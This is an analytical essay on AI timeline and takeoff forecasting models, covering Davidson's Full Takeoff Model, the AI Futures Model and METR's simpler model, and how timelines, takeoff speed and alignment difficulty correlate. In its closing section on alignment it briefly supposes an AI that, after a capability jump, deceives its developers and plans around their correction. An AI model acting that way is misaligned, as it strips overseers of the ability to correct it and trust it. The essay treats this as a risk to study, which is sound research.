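In 2023 the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, published Tom Davidson's Full Takeoff Model. Epoch AI wrote the code and ran the simulations. In *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*, Davidson (2023) asked whether human-level AI will be "a bolt from the blue" or whether AI that is nearly as capable will exist many years earlier. Newer data have made the model's dates outdated, but it is still useful for studying correlation because the same inputs determine both when human-level AI arrives and how fast takeoff is.

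The model extends Bio Anchors, an earlier forecast by Ajeya Cotra. Bio Anchors starts from a range of guesses about the compute needed to train artificial general intelligence (AGI) with 2020 algorithms. Algorithmic progress lowers this requirement at a steady rate while training runs grow, and AGI arrives when the largest run meets the requirement. Davidson made two main changes. Hardware and algorithms now improve faster when research spending rises, and AI systems speed up that research before they can do all of it. With the same range of guesses about the requirement, the median date for AGI moved from 2053 to 2043.

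### The two central inputs

The first central input is the compute needed to train AGI, which Davidson defines as AI that can readily perform virtually all cognitive tasks as well as a human professional. "Readily" means using AI for the task would be profitable and organisations could make the necessary adjustments within a year. Davidson's median estimate is 10<sup>36</sup> operations with 2020 algorithms. The report's figure for a large training run of the time is 3 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations, so effective compute would have to grow by about 11.5 orders of magnitude to reach that median.

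The second is the gap in effective compute between AI that can readily perform 20 percent of cognitive tasks and AI that can perform all of them, with each task weighted by what people earned from it in 2020. Takeoff in this model is the time it takes to cross this gap. At the start of takeoff, AI could add about $10 trillion a year to the world economy. Takeoff does not include progress from AGI to superintelligence, which Davidson expects to take less than a year.

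Davidson's best guess for the gap is 4 OOMs, with anything from 1 to 8 plausible. The evidence is indirect. GPT-3 used about 300 times as much training compute as GPT-2, and Davidson guesses that two more jumps of that size might cross the gap, which suggests 5 OOMs. Extrapolating the relationship between brain size and IQ suggests only about 2. If the hardest tasks require training on problems that take months instead of seconds, the gap is more than 5. In *Takeoff speed report, reviewer questions*, an unnamed reviewer objects to averaging such figures, arguing that several of them are lower bounds, so the largest should count for more than the average.

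### From the gap to a takeoff time

The basic calculation is a distance divided by a speed:

takeoff time ≈ gap ÷ average yearly growth of effective compute.

Davidson first leaves out any help from AI. Without it, effective compute in the largest training run initially grows by about 0.7 OOMs a year, partly because companies devote a rising share of the world's AI chips to a single run. Once that share reaches its ceiling, growth slows to about 0.4 OOMs a year. Growth averages about 0.5 OOMs a year over the whole gap, so crossing its 4 OOMs takes 8 years. Treating investment more carefully and adding further bottlenecks raises this to about 12 years.

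Automation then cuts the 12 years to 5. When AI takes over half of all research tasks, researchers can move to the other half, which at least doubles their output. Davidson illustrates the effect on takeoff with a simplified calculation. Let x be the share of tasks that AI cannot yet do, and suppose x falls by 1 per unit of time when AI gives no help. Going from x = 0.8 (20 percent automation) to x = 0 takes 0.8 units. If x instead falls at a rate of 1/x, because people concentrate on the remaining tasks, it takes 0.8²/2 = 0.32 units. Takeoff is 2.5 times as fast, about what the full model gives.

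The last step, a Monte Carlo simulation, lowers the median takeoff to about 3 years. Part of the reduction comes from the possibility that AI research is easier to automate than the rest of the economy, in which case AI would already be doing much of its own research by the time it could do 20 percent of all tasks. The rest comes from dependence between the two central inputs.

### Where dependence enters

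The gap cannot be larger than the distance from existing AI to AGI. Suppose the software samples a training requirement for AGI of 10<sup>30</sup> operations and a gap of 6 orders of magnitude. An AI that can do 20 percent of cognitive tasks would then need 10<sup>24</sup> operations. Developers had already trained systems with more than that by 2023, and those systems could not do 20 percent of cognitive tasks.

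The simulation removes such pairs. If a draw implies that existing AI could already automate more than 1 percent of the economy or 5 percent of hardware and software research, the software redraws every input except the training requirement. This lowers the median gap from 4 OOMs to 3.3 and the median takeoff from about 5 years to 4. It would also correlate the training requirement with the gap, though the two started out independent, because a requirement of 10<sup>30</sup> allows only a small gap while one of 10<sup>40</sup> allows almost any size.

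Davidson also wrote correlations directly into the draws. The strongest is between growth rates of investment in different areas of AI. A medium correlation links the training requirement to the gap, because if AGI needs a kind of training that uses a great deal of compute, methods that use less could plausibly handle 20 percent of tasks long before AGI. Another medium correlation links a low training requirement to fast growth in investment, since spending would start from a lower base. These correlations are Davidson's judgements about the world, and Davidson suspects that they are too strong and make extreme results too common. The limits on each input's range make extreme results less common.

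### What the simulations gave

Davidson ran the simulation twice, the second time for readers who think AGI is easier to build. The median requirement for AGI in the second run is about 10<sup>31</sup> operations, five orders of magnitude lower than in the first.

| Percentile | Full automation, requirement ~10<sup>36</sup> | Takeoff (years) | Full automation, requirement ~10<sup>31</sup> | Takeoff (years) |
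|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10th | 2030 | 0.8 | 2027 | 0.5 |
| 20th | 2033 | 1.2 | 2029 | 0.7 |
| 50th | 2043 | 2.9 | 2034 | 1.7 |
| 80th | 2070 | 7.6 | 2044 | 3.9 |
| 90th | 2100 or later | 12.5 | 2055 | 6.1 |

The takeoff figures cover only simulations that reach full automation before 2100. *Description of the Full Takeoff Model*, a mathematical guide to the model, gives slightly different medians of 2045 and 3.6 years. The often-quoted date of 2040 comes from a single run with best-guess inputs. Davidson's own takeoff forecast kept a median of 3 years but had a wider range, with a 10 percent chance of less than 0.3 years and a 10 percent chance of more than 20 years. The wider range allows for sudden jumps in capability, which the model leaves out, and for delays in putting AI to use.

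Lowering the requirement brings AGI forward by almost ten years and shortens takeoff by more than a third. Within the first simulation, late starts also seem to go with long takeoffs. The 10th-percentile dates for 20 percent and 100 percent automation are 1.9 years apart, the medians are 5 years apart, and the 80th percentiles are 11.5 years apart. These gaps are not takeoff times, because percentiles of two dates need not come from the same simulated futures. But the range from the 10th to the 80th percentile is 31 years for 20 percent automation and 41 years for full automation. By a rough calculation, the second range would be only about 35 years if takeoff time were independent of the starting date.

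### Two opposite relations

*What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds* makes two seemingly contradictory claims: the easier AGI is to develop, the faster takeoff will be, but for a given difficulty, a slower takeoff means AGI arrives earlier.

The first statement follows partly from the limit on the gap. Davidson's other reason is that if AGI is easy, the largest training run will still use a small share of the world's AI chips when takeoff begins, so companies can cross much of the gap just by raising that share. If AGI is hard, they will probably have already raised it as far as they can.

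The second statement is about how the total distance is divided. For a given training requirement, a wider gap means that AI able to do 20 percent of tasks needs less compute, so it arrives sooner and has longer to speed up research. Davidson found that narrowing the gap enough to shorten takeoff by two years delays full automation by three years.

An example with invented distances shows how both can be true. Effective compute grows by 0.5 OOMs a year until AI can do 20 percent of tasks, and by 1.25 OOMs a year after that. AGI is either 6 or 12 OOMs away.

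| World | Distance to AGI (OOMs) | Gap (OOMs) | Wait for 20 percent automation (years) | Takeoff (years) | Wait for AGI (years) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy AGI, narrow gap | 6 | 1.25 | 9.5 | 1 | 10.5 |
| Easy AGI, wide gap | 6 | 3.75 | 4.5 | 3 | 7.5 |
| Hard AGI, narrow gap | 12 | 5 | 14 | 4 | 18 |
| Hard AGI, wide gap | 12 | 7.5 | 9 | 6 | 15 |

In both the easy and the hard pair, the world with the slower takeoff gets AGI three years earlier. Each OOM that moves from before the 20 percent mark to after it takes 0.8 years instead of 2, so takeoff gets 0.8 years longer and the total wait for AGI gets 1.2 years shorter. Davidson found the same ratio in the full model, with AGI arriving three years earlier when takeoff is two years longer. Across all four worlds, however, the correlation between the length of takeoff and the wait for AGI is +0.57, because difficulty lengthens both. This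 reversal is an example of Simpson's paradox.

How a forecaster should relate timelines to takeoff speed depends on what they already know. If they are unsure how hard AGI is and become convinced that it will arrive soon, they should also expect a faster takeoff. A forecaster with a firm view of the difficulty should expect a slower takeoff and earlier AGI on becoming convinced that the gap is wide. Few people have a firm view, since guesses about the training requirement span many orders of magnitude. When Davidson tested one input at a time, the training requirement affected takeoff speed most, followed by the gap.

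The full *Takeoff speeds report* lists the fixed-difficulty relation as one reason to care about takeoff speed, along with the time available for alignment research and the risk that a fast takeoff concentrates power. The reviewer found the relation counter-intuitive and advised Davidson to point it out wherever it comes up. The reviewer also asked for the correlation between each input and the two results across all the simulations, because tests that change one input and leave the rest at their defaults can mislead. Those correlations would still combine the effects of the limit on the gap, the chip shares and the correlations that Davidson built into the sampling of inputs. Rerunning the simulation with the built-in correlations set to zero would show how much they contribute.

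### Does the fixed-difficulty relation hold outside the model?

Davidson offered the fixed-difficulty relation as a lesson even for readers who reject the model's focus on compute. One critic replied that the relation is only a fact about the model's equations. Widening the gap with every other input fixed does bring AGI forward in the model, but whatever widens the gap in reality may change other things too. The critic concluded that the claim holds only if, for a given training requirement, the causes of slow takeoff are independent of the causes of long timelines.

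In the critic's example, AI is unexpectedly hard to fit into existing work. That could widen the gap from 4 orders of magnitude to 7, make AI a poorer substitute for human researchers, and remove the option of giving a weaker AI more time to think instead of training a stronger one. With all three changes and the same requirement of 10<sup>36</sup> operations, the model gives a slower takeoff and later AGI.

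This objection to the general claim is sound, but the relation can hold without full independence. In the four-world example, a wide gap brings AGI forward by three years. A cause that widened the gap and also delayed everything by one year would still leave AGI two years earlier, and the relation would reverse only if the delay exceeded three years. The cause of the slow takeoff matters most. In the world with easy AGI and a wide gap, AI might help research less than expected, so that effective compute grows by 0.75 OOMs a year during takeoff instead of 1.25. Takeoff would then last five years instead of three, and AGI would arrive two years later. The fixed-difficulty relation therefore applies when takeoff is slow because the gap is wide, but not to every kind of slow takeoff.

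Davidson's claim that takeoff will not last more than ten years unless AGI is very hard to develop has a similar weakness. Davidson struggled to make the model produce such a long takeoff when AGI required fewer than 10<sup>38</sup> operations. But the model has no input for training data. A shortage of good data for the harder tasks could delay automation and discourage investors, making takeoff slow even if AGI needed only moderate compute.

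The reviewer also questioned the structural assumption that effective compute is hardware multiplied by software. Multiplying the two leaves out the scale effect that Gundlach and colleagues later measured. The reviewer calculated that an improvement like the switch from LSTMs to Transformers could be worth about 150 times more at 10<sup>36</sup> operations than at 10<sup>24</sup>.

### How the code spaces the thresholds

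The critic also found a dependence that is visible only in the code. The software needs a compute threshold for every level of automation, but the user supplies only the AGI requirement and the gap. The code divides the gap, in OOMs, into seven equal steps and puts 50 percent automation four steps below AGI, 20 percent seven steps below, 10 percent eight and a half steps below and 5 percent nine and a half steps below. A wider gap therefore also spreads out the thresholds below 20 percent.

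Suppose a forecaster decides that the last tasks are harder to automate than previously thought, but does not change the estimate of the compute needed to automate 20 percent of tasks. The requirement for AGI rises from 10<sup>36</sup> to 10<sup>39</sup> operations, and the gap rises from 4 orders of magnitude to 7.

| Share of cognitive tasks | Threshold before the change (operations) | Threshold after the change (operations) |
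|---|---|---|
| 100 percent | 10<sup>36</sup> | 10<sup>39</sup> |
| 50 percent | 10<sup>33.7</sup> | 10<sup>35</sup> |
| 20 percent | 10<sup>32</sup> | 10<sup>32</sup> |
| 10 percent | 10<sup>31.1</sup> | 10<sup>30.5</sup> |
| 5 percent | 10<sup>30.6</sup> | 10<sup>29.5</sup> |

The forecaster changed only the hardest tasks, but the easiest tasks have become easier too. In the model, investors "wake up" to AI's potential when it can automate 6 percent of tasks, and investment then grows faster. The new thresholds bring that moment forward by about 2.5 years. The critic wrote a version of the code that ties the early thresholds to the 20 percent level. In this version, the same change does not move the early milestones, and takeoff lasts about 11 years instead of 8.6.

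According to the critic, Davidson replied that if tasks are close together in difficulty above the 20 percent level, they should also be closer together below it, other things being equal. This is reasonable if the gap from 20 to 100 percent is wide for a general reason, such as AI improving only slowly with more compute, but less convincing if the reason applies only to the last tasks, such as a need for a different kind of training. Davidson had chosen the spacing partly for convenience, and expected the gap from about 1 to 20 percent to be at least as large as the gap from 20 to 100, but the code makes it about half as large.

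### The update with newer data

By late 2024 the model's growth rates were clearly too low. Effective compute in the largest training runs was growing about 12× a year (1.08 orders of magnitude), roughly 4× from physical compute and 3× from better algorithms. The interactive version of the model had assumed about 2.5× a year (0.40 orders of magnitude).

Part of the error came from a deliberately cautious assumption. Most measurements showed algorithms doubling in efficiency every one to two years, but Davidson followed Bio Anchors in assuming 2.5 years for AGI. Davidson noted at the time that a faster rate would bring AGI forward by two to five years and speed up takeoff. An error in this input therefore shifts both forecasts in the same direction.

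A later update of the model used the new growth rates, which moved full automation from 2040 to late 2034. Its second change was to assume that the best systems of late 2024, trained with about 10<sup>27</sup> effective operations, could already automate 2.5 percent of AI research tasks. With 6 OOMs between 1 percent and 100 percent automation, AGI would need about 2 × 10<sup>32</sup> operations instead of 10<sup>36</sup>. This change alone moved the date to 2032. With both changes, the model gave late 2028, and the main period of automation shrank from about four years to two or three. The combined shift of about 11 years is smaller than the sum of the separate shifts, 13 years or so, because faster growth saves less time when AGI needs less compute.

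The second change also reverses the fixed-difficulty relation. Davidson had subtracted the gap from the requirement for AGI to estimate when partial automation would begin. The update instead started from existing systems and added the gap to estimate the requirement. A wider gap now makes AGI harder, which means both a later date and a slower takeoff. Davidson had mentioned this alternative in 2023, suggesting in the case for a slow takeoff that the gap could set a lower limit on the training requirement. Under the new method, overestimating the gap makes the forecast date too late and the forecast takeoff too slow, and underestimating it has the opposite effect on both.

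The update's aggressive and conservative scenarios put full automation in 2026 and 2035. The aggressive scenario assumes that 10 percent of research tasks are already automated, that the gap from 1 to 100 percent is only 4.5 OOMs, and that growth does not slow. The conservative scenario assumes 1 percent, 8 OOMs and a sharp slowdown. Each scenario sets every input to move the date in the same direction, which is plausible only if the inputs are strongly correlated.

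## The AI Futures Model and METR's simpler model

In April 2025 the AI Futures Project published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over coding at the leading company and reaches superintelligence about a year later. In December 2025 the group replaced the forecasting models behind the scenario with the AI Futures Model. Like Davidson's Full Takeoff Model, it measures progress in effective compute and lets AI speed up research before AI can do all of it. The group estimates the compute needed for automated coding from test results and continues each simulation past full automation to superintelligence.

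### Three stages

The first stage ends with the Automated Coder. The model takes the trend in METR's time horizon, restates it in terms of effective compute instead of time, and extends it until AI can do tasks as long as the forecaster thinks full automation requires. Daniel Kokotajlo, the scenario's lead author, set this length at three years of human work. Eli Lifland, the model's first author, set it at about 130 years. As effective compute approaches the required level, AI does a growing share of coding tasks and human programmers concentrate on the rest. The company can then set up experiments faster, but its supply of chips still limits how many it can run.

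In the second stage, AI gains research taste, the skill of choosing research directions and experiments and learning from the results. This stage ends with a Superhuman AI Researcher, which matches the best human researcher's taste and makes human researchers obsolete. The third stage ends with superintelligence, which surpasses the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks by twice the gap between the best humans and the median professional.

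Whether takeoff is fast depends mainly on two numbers, which Lifland explains in a podcast interview, AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*. Each OOM of software efficiency improves research taste by m OOMs, and achieving it takes β OOMs of accumulated research. For taste to double, accumulated research must therefore grow by a factor of 2<sup>β/m</sup>, while research itself now proceeds twice as fast. If taste is the only thing improving,

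length of each doubling ÷ length of the one before = 2<sup>β/m − 1</sup>.

Doublings get shorter if m is greater than β. With Lifland's median inputs, β/m is about 1.27 and each doubling takes 20 percent longer than the last. The *AI 2027* model had a ratio of about 0.7. At that ratio, if the first doubling took six months, all later ones would fit into the following 14 months, until AI approached the limits of intelligence. Growth in compute and further automation of coding make takeoff somewhat faster than the ratio alone implies.

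### Inputs that affect both the date and the takeoff

| Input | Effect on the date of the Automated Coder | Effect on takeoff |
|---|---|---|
| Growth in chips and research staff | Faster growth brings it forward | Faster growth shortens takeoff |
| How quickly ideas become harder to find (β) | Slows software progress | Helps decide whether doublings get shorter |
| How far scarce chips limit the value of extra coding | Limits the gain from partial automation | Limits the gain from full automation |
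| How quickly research taste improves | Small, since AI first replaces the weakest researchers | Very large |
| Time horizon trend and required task length | Very large | Indirect, mainly through the starting date |

In the simulations, early arrival goes with fast takeoff. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* reports that with Lifland's inputs successive doublings get shorter in 38 percent of simulations, and that in 17 percent they shorten at least as sharply as in the *AI 2027* model. The second figure rises to 35 percent among simulations that reach a superhuman coder in 2027. (A superhuman coder is a stronger milestone than the Automated Coder. It matches a company's whole coding staff after every member has become as good as the best, works 30 times as fast and has 30 copies.)

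By these percentages, a simulation with such sharp acceleration is 2.6 times as likely to reach a superhuman coder in 2027 as one without it. If 5 to 15 percent of all simulations get there that year, and arrival date and sharpness of acceleration both follow bell curves, the correlation between earlier arrival and sharper acceleration is modest, roughly 0.3 to 0.4. At 0.35, knowing the exact arrival date would reduce the spread in how sharply progress accelerates by only 6 percent.

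The model's makers give two reasons for the link. Some inputs strengthen the effect of automation both before and after the superhuman coder arrives. The makers also correlated the inputs for how quickly coding improves with those for how quickly research taste improves. The announcement does not give the size of these correlations, so readers cannot tell from it how much of the rise from 17 to 35 percent they cause.

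There is some reason to link the two skills. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) mentions early test results suggesting that AI's research taste is better than expected, and Brendan Halstead takes this as a sign that human-level coding is also nearer. But developers can train AI on any task that a computer can score, which covers much of coding but little of the judgement needed to choose a good experiment. Coding could therefore improve quickly while taste lags.

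A reader found another link in the discussion below the announcement. Changing only an input to the time horizon trend, which should affect only the first stage, lengthened takeoff from 2.7 years to more than four. One of the developers suspected that the later arrival of the Automated Coder was responsible, because the model assumes that compute grows more slowly in later years. The developer then delayed the Automated Coder to about the start of 2040 in two different ways, and both times superintelligence followed four years and two months later. Uncertainty about the time horizon trend therefore produces some correlation between late arrival and slow takeoff, even if every input is drawn independently.

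Lifland's personal forecasts also suggest a loose link between arrival date and takeoff speed. In the interview, Lifland put the Automated Coder at about 2032 and AI that dominates top experts at about 2035, but gave a median of only 1.25 years for the time between them. If later arrival always meant slower takeoff, the medians would add, and the second date would be about 2033. Lifland attributes the difference to the long tails of both distributions.

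### Would a later start mean a slower takeoff?

Kokotajlo is not sure that the model has the direction of the link right. In the December announcement, he suggested that takeoff could be extremely fast on long timelines because companies would have accumulated vast amounts of compute by then. The first methods to cross the threshold would probably also use compute inefficiently, leaving room for rapid efficiency gains.

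The model emphasises the growth of compute, while Kokotajlo emphasises the stock. In the model's equations, a large stock of chips helps less than one might expect because researchers have already used those chips to find the easier improvements. Kokotajlo's argument is strongest if the Automated Coder depends on a new method that arrives late, because researchers could then use the whole stock of chips on unexplored ideas. If gradual improvements to today's methods produce the Automated Coder, researchers will already have found the easier improvements, and slower chip growth will matter more.

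A forecaster who takes both possibilities seriously might end up with a correlation near zero because two strong, opposite relationships cancel out. That forecaster should be more interested in how the Automated Coder arrives than in when it arrives.

The way forecasters adjust a model's results can also change the correlation. In August 2026 Halstead considered the model overconfident about early automation and reweighted its simulations to match a more cautious forecast. Reweighting keeps each simulated date paired with its takeoff time, so giving more weight to later dates also gives more weight to slower takeoffs. In his December adjustments, Kokotajlo treated the date and the takeoff separately, which suits someone who doubts that the two are linked.

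### One input that moves the date by two decades

The model's "doubling difficulty growth factor" compares the effective compute needed for each doubling of the time horizon with that needed for the previous doubling. At 1, every doubling is equally hard. At 0.9, each takes 90 percent as many orders of magnitude of effective compute as the last, so the time horizon becomes infinite after a finite amount of progress. METR (2026) warns that there is little data on this input, which can move the forecast for the Automated Coder from 2028 to 2050. METR's other account of the model gives a range of 2028 to 2049.

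The input also changes how much the required task length matters. Suppose AI now has a time horizon of five hours, as Claude Opus 4.5 roughly did, and effective compute grows steadily. At a factor of 1, reaching one working year takes 8.6 times as long as the first doubling, and reaching 125 years takes 15.6 times as long. At 0.9, the figures are 6.0 and 8.1. Raising the requirement for coding from one year to 125 therefore delays the date by seven initial doubling times at a factor of 1 and by about two at 0.9.

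A forecaster may not estimate the two inputs independently either. Kokotajlo noted that switching to a factor of 1, with the other inputs unchanged, would move the forecast for the Automated Coder from 2029 to 2034, but he doubted that they should stay unchanged. If the time horizon can never become infinite, "a time horizon of three years" must mean something different, so the required time horizon needs a new estimate.

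### METR's model with eight inputs

Thomas Kwa of METR wanted a model that did without this input. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032*, which Kwa published in February 2026, reduces the AI Futures Model's 33 parameters to eight. It has two equations:

rate of improvement in S = (L / (1 − f))<sup>α</sup> × C<sup>ζ</sup> × S<sup>1−β</sup>

f = σ(v × [log(C × S) − log E]).

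S is software efficiency, C is compute, L is human research labour, and f is the fraction of research tasks that AI can do. Humans work only on the remaining tasks, so each of those gets 1/(1 − f) times as much labour. That is twice as much at 50 percent automation and 100 times as much at 99 percent. The exponent α reduces the benefit, since adding people to a task has diminishing returns. At α = 0.2, near the middle of Kwa's range, a hundredfold increase in labour per task multiplies research output by only 2.5. The exponent ζ accounts for diminishing returns to compute, and a higher β makes further improvements harder as software advances.

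In the second equation, σ is an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1, and E is the effective compute at which AI can do half of all research tasks. The input v sets how steeply automation rises from there. Within Kwa's range for v, going from 50 to 99 percent automation takes 3.0 to 8.4 OOMs of effective compute. More automation speeds up software progress, which raises effective compute and leads to more automation.

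Kwa draws all the inputs independently, but some quantities in the equations are still correlated. The inputs include the sum of α and ζ and labour's share of that sum, rather than the two exponents themselves. A higher share raises α and lowers ζ, so the exponents have a correlation of about −0.65 if the distributions are symmetric. Drawing α and ζ independently would be a different assumption, so "independent inputs" is ambiguous unless the modeller specifies which quantities are inputs.

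The median simulation reaches 99 percent automation of AI research in 2032. With Lifland's inputs, the AI Futures Model had given about the same date for the arrival of a superhuman coder. Kwa concluded that the larger model's results are fairly robust to simplification.

The similar date is weak evidence about whether correlation matters. As the earlier example with compute and algorithms showed, correlation can widen the range without changing the median. Kwa's inputs also came largely from other timeline models and from asking around, and the assumed path of compute after 2030 is modeled on the one in the AI Futures Model, so the two models should give similar dates. Because Kwa's model leaves out superhuman research taste, it does not predict takeoff and cannot be used to test the link between takeoff and timelines.

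Correlation would matter most at the late end of Kwa's forecast, because automation happens after 2036 mainly when v is low and β is high. The chance that both fall in the least favourable fifth of their ranges is 4 percent if they are independent and about 9 percent if their correlation is 0.5. A correlation is plausible, since both would be unfavourable if AI progress were generally harder than recent trends suggest.

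METR also quotes Kwa's view that any reasonable model will predict superhuman AI researchers before 2036 unless progress "hits a wall" or someone deliberately slows it. For Kwa, hitting a wall means that growth in compute and staff slows around 2030, no new architecture appears, and laboratories find no new uses for their resources. This combination would be unlikely if the events were independent, but a collapse in investment could contribute to all of them.

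### Three methods, one date

AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) brought Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder forward from late 2029 to mid-2028 and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. Kokotajlo had shortened the estimated doubling time of the time horizon from 5.5 months to 4 and reduced the required task length from three years to one. Claude Opus 4.6 contributed to both changes. A simulation that draws these two inputs independently leaves out the possibility that one surprising AI system will change both.

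The August 2026 update added two alternatives to the time horizon for estimating how capable an Automated Coder must be. One extrapolates coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up programmers at AI companies. The other extrapolates the leading company's revenue.

A simplified version of the uplift method works as follows. Kokotajlo estimated that current uplift was 2×, that its excess over 1 was doubling every five months, and that the Automated Coder corresponded to an uplift of 20×. The excess must therefore grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months. Counting from August 2026, the Automated Coder would arrive in about May 2028.

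With Kokotajlo's inputs, the uplift, revenue and time horizon methods gave nearly the same date. Kokotajlo was struck that they had done so "independently" and became somewhat more confident. He pointed out that the inputs were guesses made before anyone calculated the results. This makes deliberate tuning of his inputs unlikely. Lifland, however, had seen results from the simplified uplift model before choosing inputs for it.

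All three methods depend on effective compute. The model uses current growth in effective compute to convert a trend over time into a trend over capability, then uses projected growth to convert it back into a date. If growth stays constant, an error in the growth rate cancels out, so the shared dependence matters less for near dates than it may seem. The methods mainly share assumptions about how growth will change, such as how much AI will speed up research. The August update corrected an error of this kind. The old version calibrated current trends as if AI were not yet speeding up research but included the speed-up in its projections, which made the forecast dates too early.

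A more serious problem is that one person chose the required task length, uplift and revenue. Someone who already expects automated coding in 2028 may pick levels that seem right for 2028 without doing any arithmetic. Kokotajlo also adjusted the trends by judgement. Surveys of Anthropic's employees implied that uplift was doubling about every 3.5 months, which would put automated coding in late 2027 given Kokotajlo's other inputs. Kokotajlo chose a doubling time of five months, partly to defer to researchers who thought the trend was slower. For revenue, the forecasters assumed current growth of 5× to 7× a year, although Anthropic's revenue had been growing about 10× a year.

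The evidence behind the methods overlaps too. Better coding agents lengthen the time horizon and increase both uplift and revenue. Much of the data on uplift and revenue also comes from one company. If coding agents improved more slowly, all three trends would probably slow.

The less accurate each method is, the more surprising their agreement should be. If their errors were independent, each with a standard deviation of two years, all three dates would fall within six months of one another only about 2 percent of the time. Agreement that close would suggest either that the methods are much more accurate than this or that they share inputs. If their errors have a correlation of 0.8, the three methods provide as much information as about 1.15 independent ones, and averaging them reduces the standard deviation only from 2 years to 1.9.

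A better test would have different people choose the inputs for each method without seeing one another's answers. Agreement between the methods would then be stronger evidence, though everyone would still rely on much the same news about AI.

By November the forecasters had moved their dates earlier again. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) reported that all of them now expected a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027, if nobody deliberately slowed development. In August Kokotajlo, whose forecast was the earliest, had given this only a 50 percent chance before 2029. If the November forecast is right, the three methods that agreed in August all gave dates that were too late.

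### Is AI already speeding up AI research?

The November change followed METR's estimate that Anthropic was progressing at about twice its historical rate, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR guessed that AI caused perhaps 80 percent of the acceleration. On a logarithmic scale, that means AI alone multiplied the pace of progress by about 1.7. Evidence of strong feedback at this stage supports both earlier automation and a faster takeoff, because the same inputs determine the value of AI research labour before and after the Automated Coder.

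Kwa's first equation implies a much smaller effect. Kwa assumed that AI could do between 25 and 50 percent of research tasks in January 2026. Even at 50 percent, an α of 0.2 would make research output only 15 percent higher than without AI. With the same α, AI would have to do 93 percent of research tasks to raise output by a factor of 1.7. Either labour matters more than Kwa assumed, AI helps in ways that the equation leaves out, or METR's estimate for Anthropic is too high.

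Better measurements may be hard to obtain. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) notes that many developers now run AI agents on several tasks at once, which makes the time spent on one task a poor measure of productivity. Controlled trials also need some developers to work without AI, and Lifland's interviewer on AXRP said that hardly anyone is willing to give it up.

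## Alignment difficulty, timelines and takeoff speed

The timeline and takeoff models described so far have no input for alignment difficulty, yet people often argue about all three together. They disagree even about whether a faster takeoff goes with harder or easier alignment, partly because "alignment difficulty" has two meanings.

### Work required and work possible

Intrinsic difficulty is the amount of work that alignment requires. Practical difficulty is that amount set against the work that people and AI systems can do in time. Alignment research finishes in time if

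b × T + d × S ≥ W.

Here W is the work required, T is the number of years before takeoff begins, and S is the number of years takeoff lasts. The rates b and d are the useful alignment work done per year before and during takeoff.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that alignment requires 2,000 researcher-years. Researchers contribute 200 a year before takeoff and, with help from AI, 1,000 a year during it. If takeoff begins in four years and lasts 18 months, they complete 2,300 and finish in time. If takeoff lasts only a year, they complete 1,800 and fall short, even though the intrinsic difficulty is the same.

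Practical difficulty is the alignment work required minus the work possible in the time available, so it depends on timelines and takeoff speed by definition. Even if the work required and the work possible are independent and have equal variance, this shortfall has a correlation of −0.71 with the work possible. If a survey question about alignment difficulty doesn't specify whether it means the work required or the shortfall, any correlation between the answers and forecasts of timelines or takeoff speed may come only from this subtraction.

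A link between the intrinsic difficulty of alignment and takeoff speed needs a separate argument. Intrinsic difficulty presumably has one true value, which nobody knows, so a correlation here means that learning how fast takeoff will be should change a forecaster's estimate of that difficulty.

### If intelligence has a simple core

Some researchers think that general intelligence depends on a compact set of principles. If so, AI would improve gradually until it acquired them, and then its abilities would suddenly extend to many new areas, making takeoff fast.

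Alignment would be hard for the same reason. Developers would have tested their methods only on systems from before the jump. A method that made a weaker AI accept correction might fail once the AI could understand its situation and plan around its developers. The AI might start to deceive them at once, without first making clumsy attempts that they could catch. Developers could also need AI's help with alignment research before the jump, when AI good enough to help might exist only after it.

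People often cite human evolution as evidence for both halves of this argument. A modest change in brains produced an enormous gain in ability, which suggests a fast takeoff. Humans then stopped pursuing what evolution had selected them for, which suggests that alignment fails when ability jumps. A forecaster who finds the analogy convincing should raise their estimates of both fast takeoff and alignment failure, and one who thinks evolution is a poor guide to machine learning should lower both. Because the analogy is a single piece of evidence, using it separately for takeoff and alignment risks counting it twice.

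A jump in AI capabilities does not guarantee that alignment will be hard, because AI from before the jump might already be good enough to do most of the alignment research. This requires the useful research abilities to arrive before the dangerous ones, an assumption that gradual progress depends on less.

### If research is slow for everyone

Gradual progress lets researchers study each generation of AI before building the next. Failures would appear first in systems too weak to do much damage, and the methods that fixed them would then only need to work on a slightly stronger system. On this view, a slow takeoff makes alignment easier in practice and may also be a sign that W is smaller, since methods don't have to keep working across a sudden jump in capability.

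A slow takeoff could instead be evidence that alignment needs more labour, and a fast takeoff evidence that it needs less. A slow takeoff might mean that extra research labour produces little progress in capabilities, perhaps because small experiments are a poor guide to large systems and theory does not help much. Those obstacles would hamper alignment research too. This argument is most convincing for alignment research that resembles ordinary machine learning, where researchers try a training method and measure the result. It is less convincing if alignment depends on a conceptual problem that capabilities researchers can ignore.

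AI labour also makes the length of takeoff a less reliable guide to how much alignment research gets done. Suppose it takes 9,000 researcher-years of capability work to get from the start of takeoff to superintelligence, and alignment receives a tenth of all research labour, human and artificial, with the rest going to capabilities. Alignment then gets 1,000 researcher-years during takeoff, whether takeoff lasts six months or five years. A huge supply of AI labour would shorten takeoff by speeding up both kinds of work, but if takeoff is short because superintelligence needs only 900 researcher-years of capability work, alignment gets just 100.

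The calculation assumes that AI is equally useful for capability and alignment research. But developers can often score capability work automatically, while a flawed alignment method may look successful until the stakes are high. Long experiments and legislation also take calendar time that AI labour cannot replace. A very short takeoff is therefore still a disadvantage, though a smaller one than the number of months alone would suggest.

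### What the sign changes

The direction of the link affects the chance of finishing in time, which is one step in many estimates of overall risk. In the table, the work required and the work possible each follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, with a standard deviation of one order of magnitude. The numbers are illustrative.

| Correlation between work required and work possible | Chance of finishing if the median case has ten times the work needed | Chance of finishing if the median case has a tenth of the work needed |
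|---|---|---|
| −0.5 (hard alignment tends to come with little time) | 72% | 28% |
| 0 | 76% | 24% |
| +0.5 (hard alignment tends to come with more time) | 84% | 16% |

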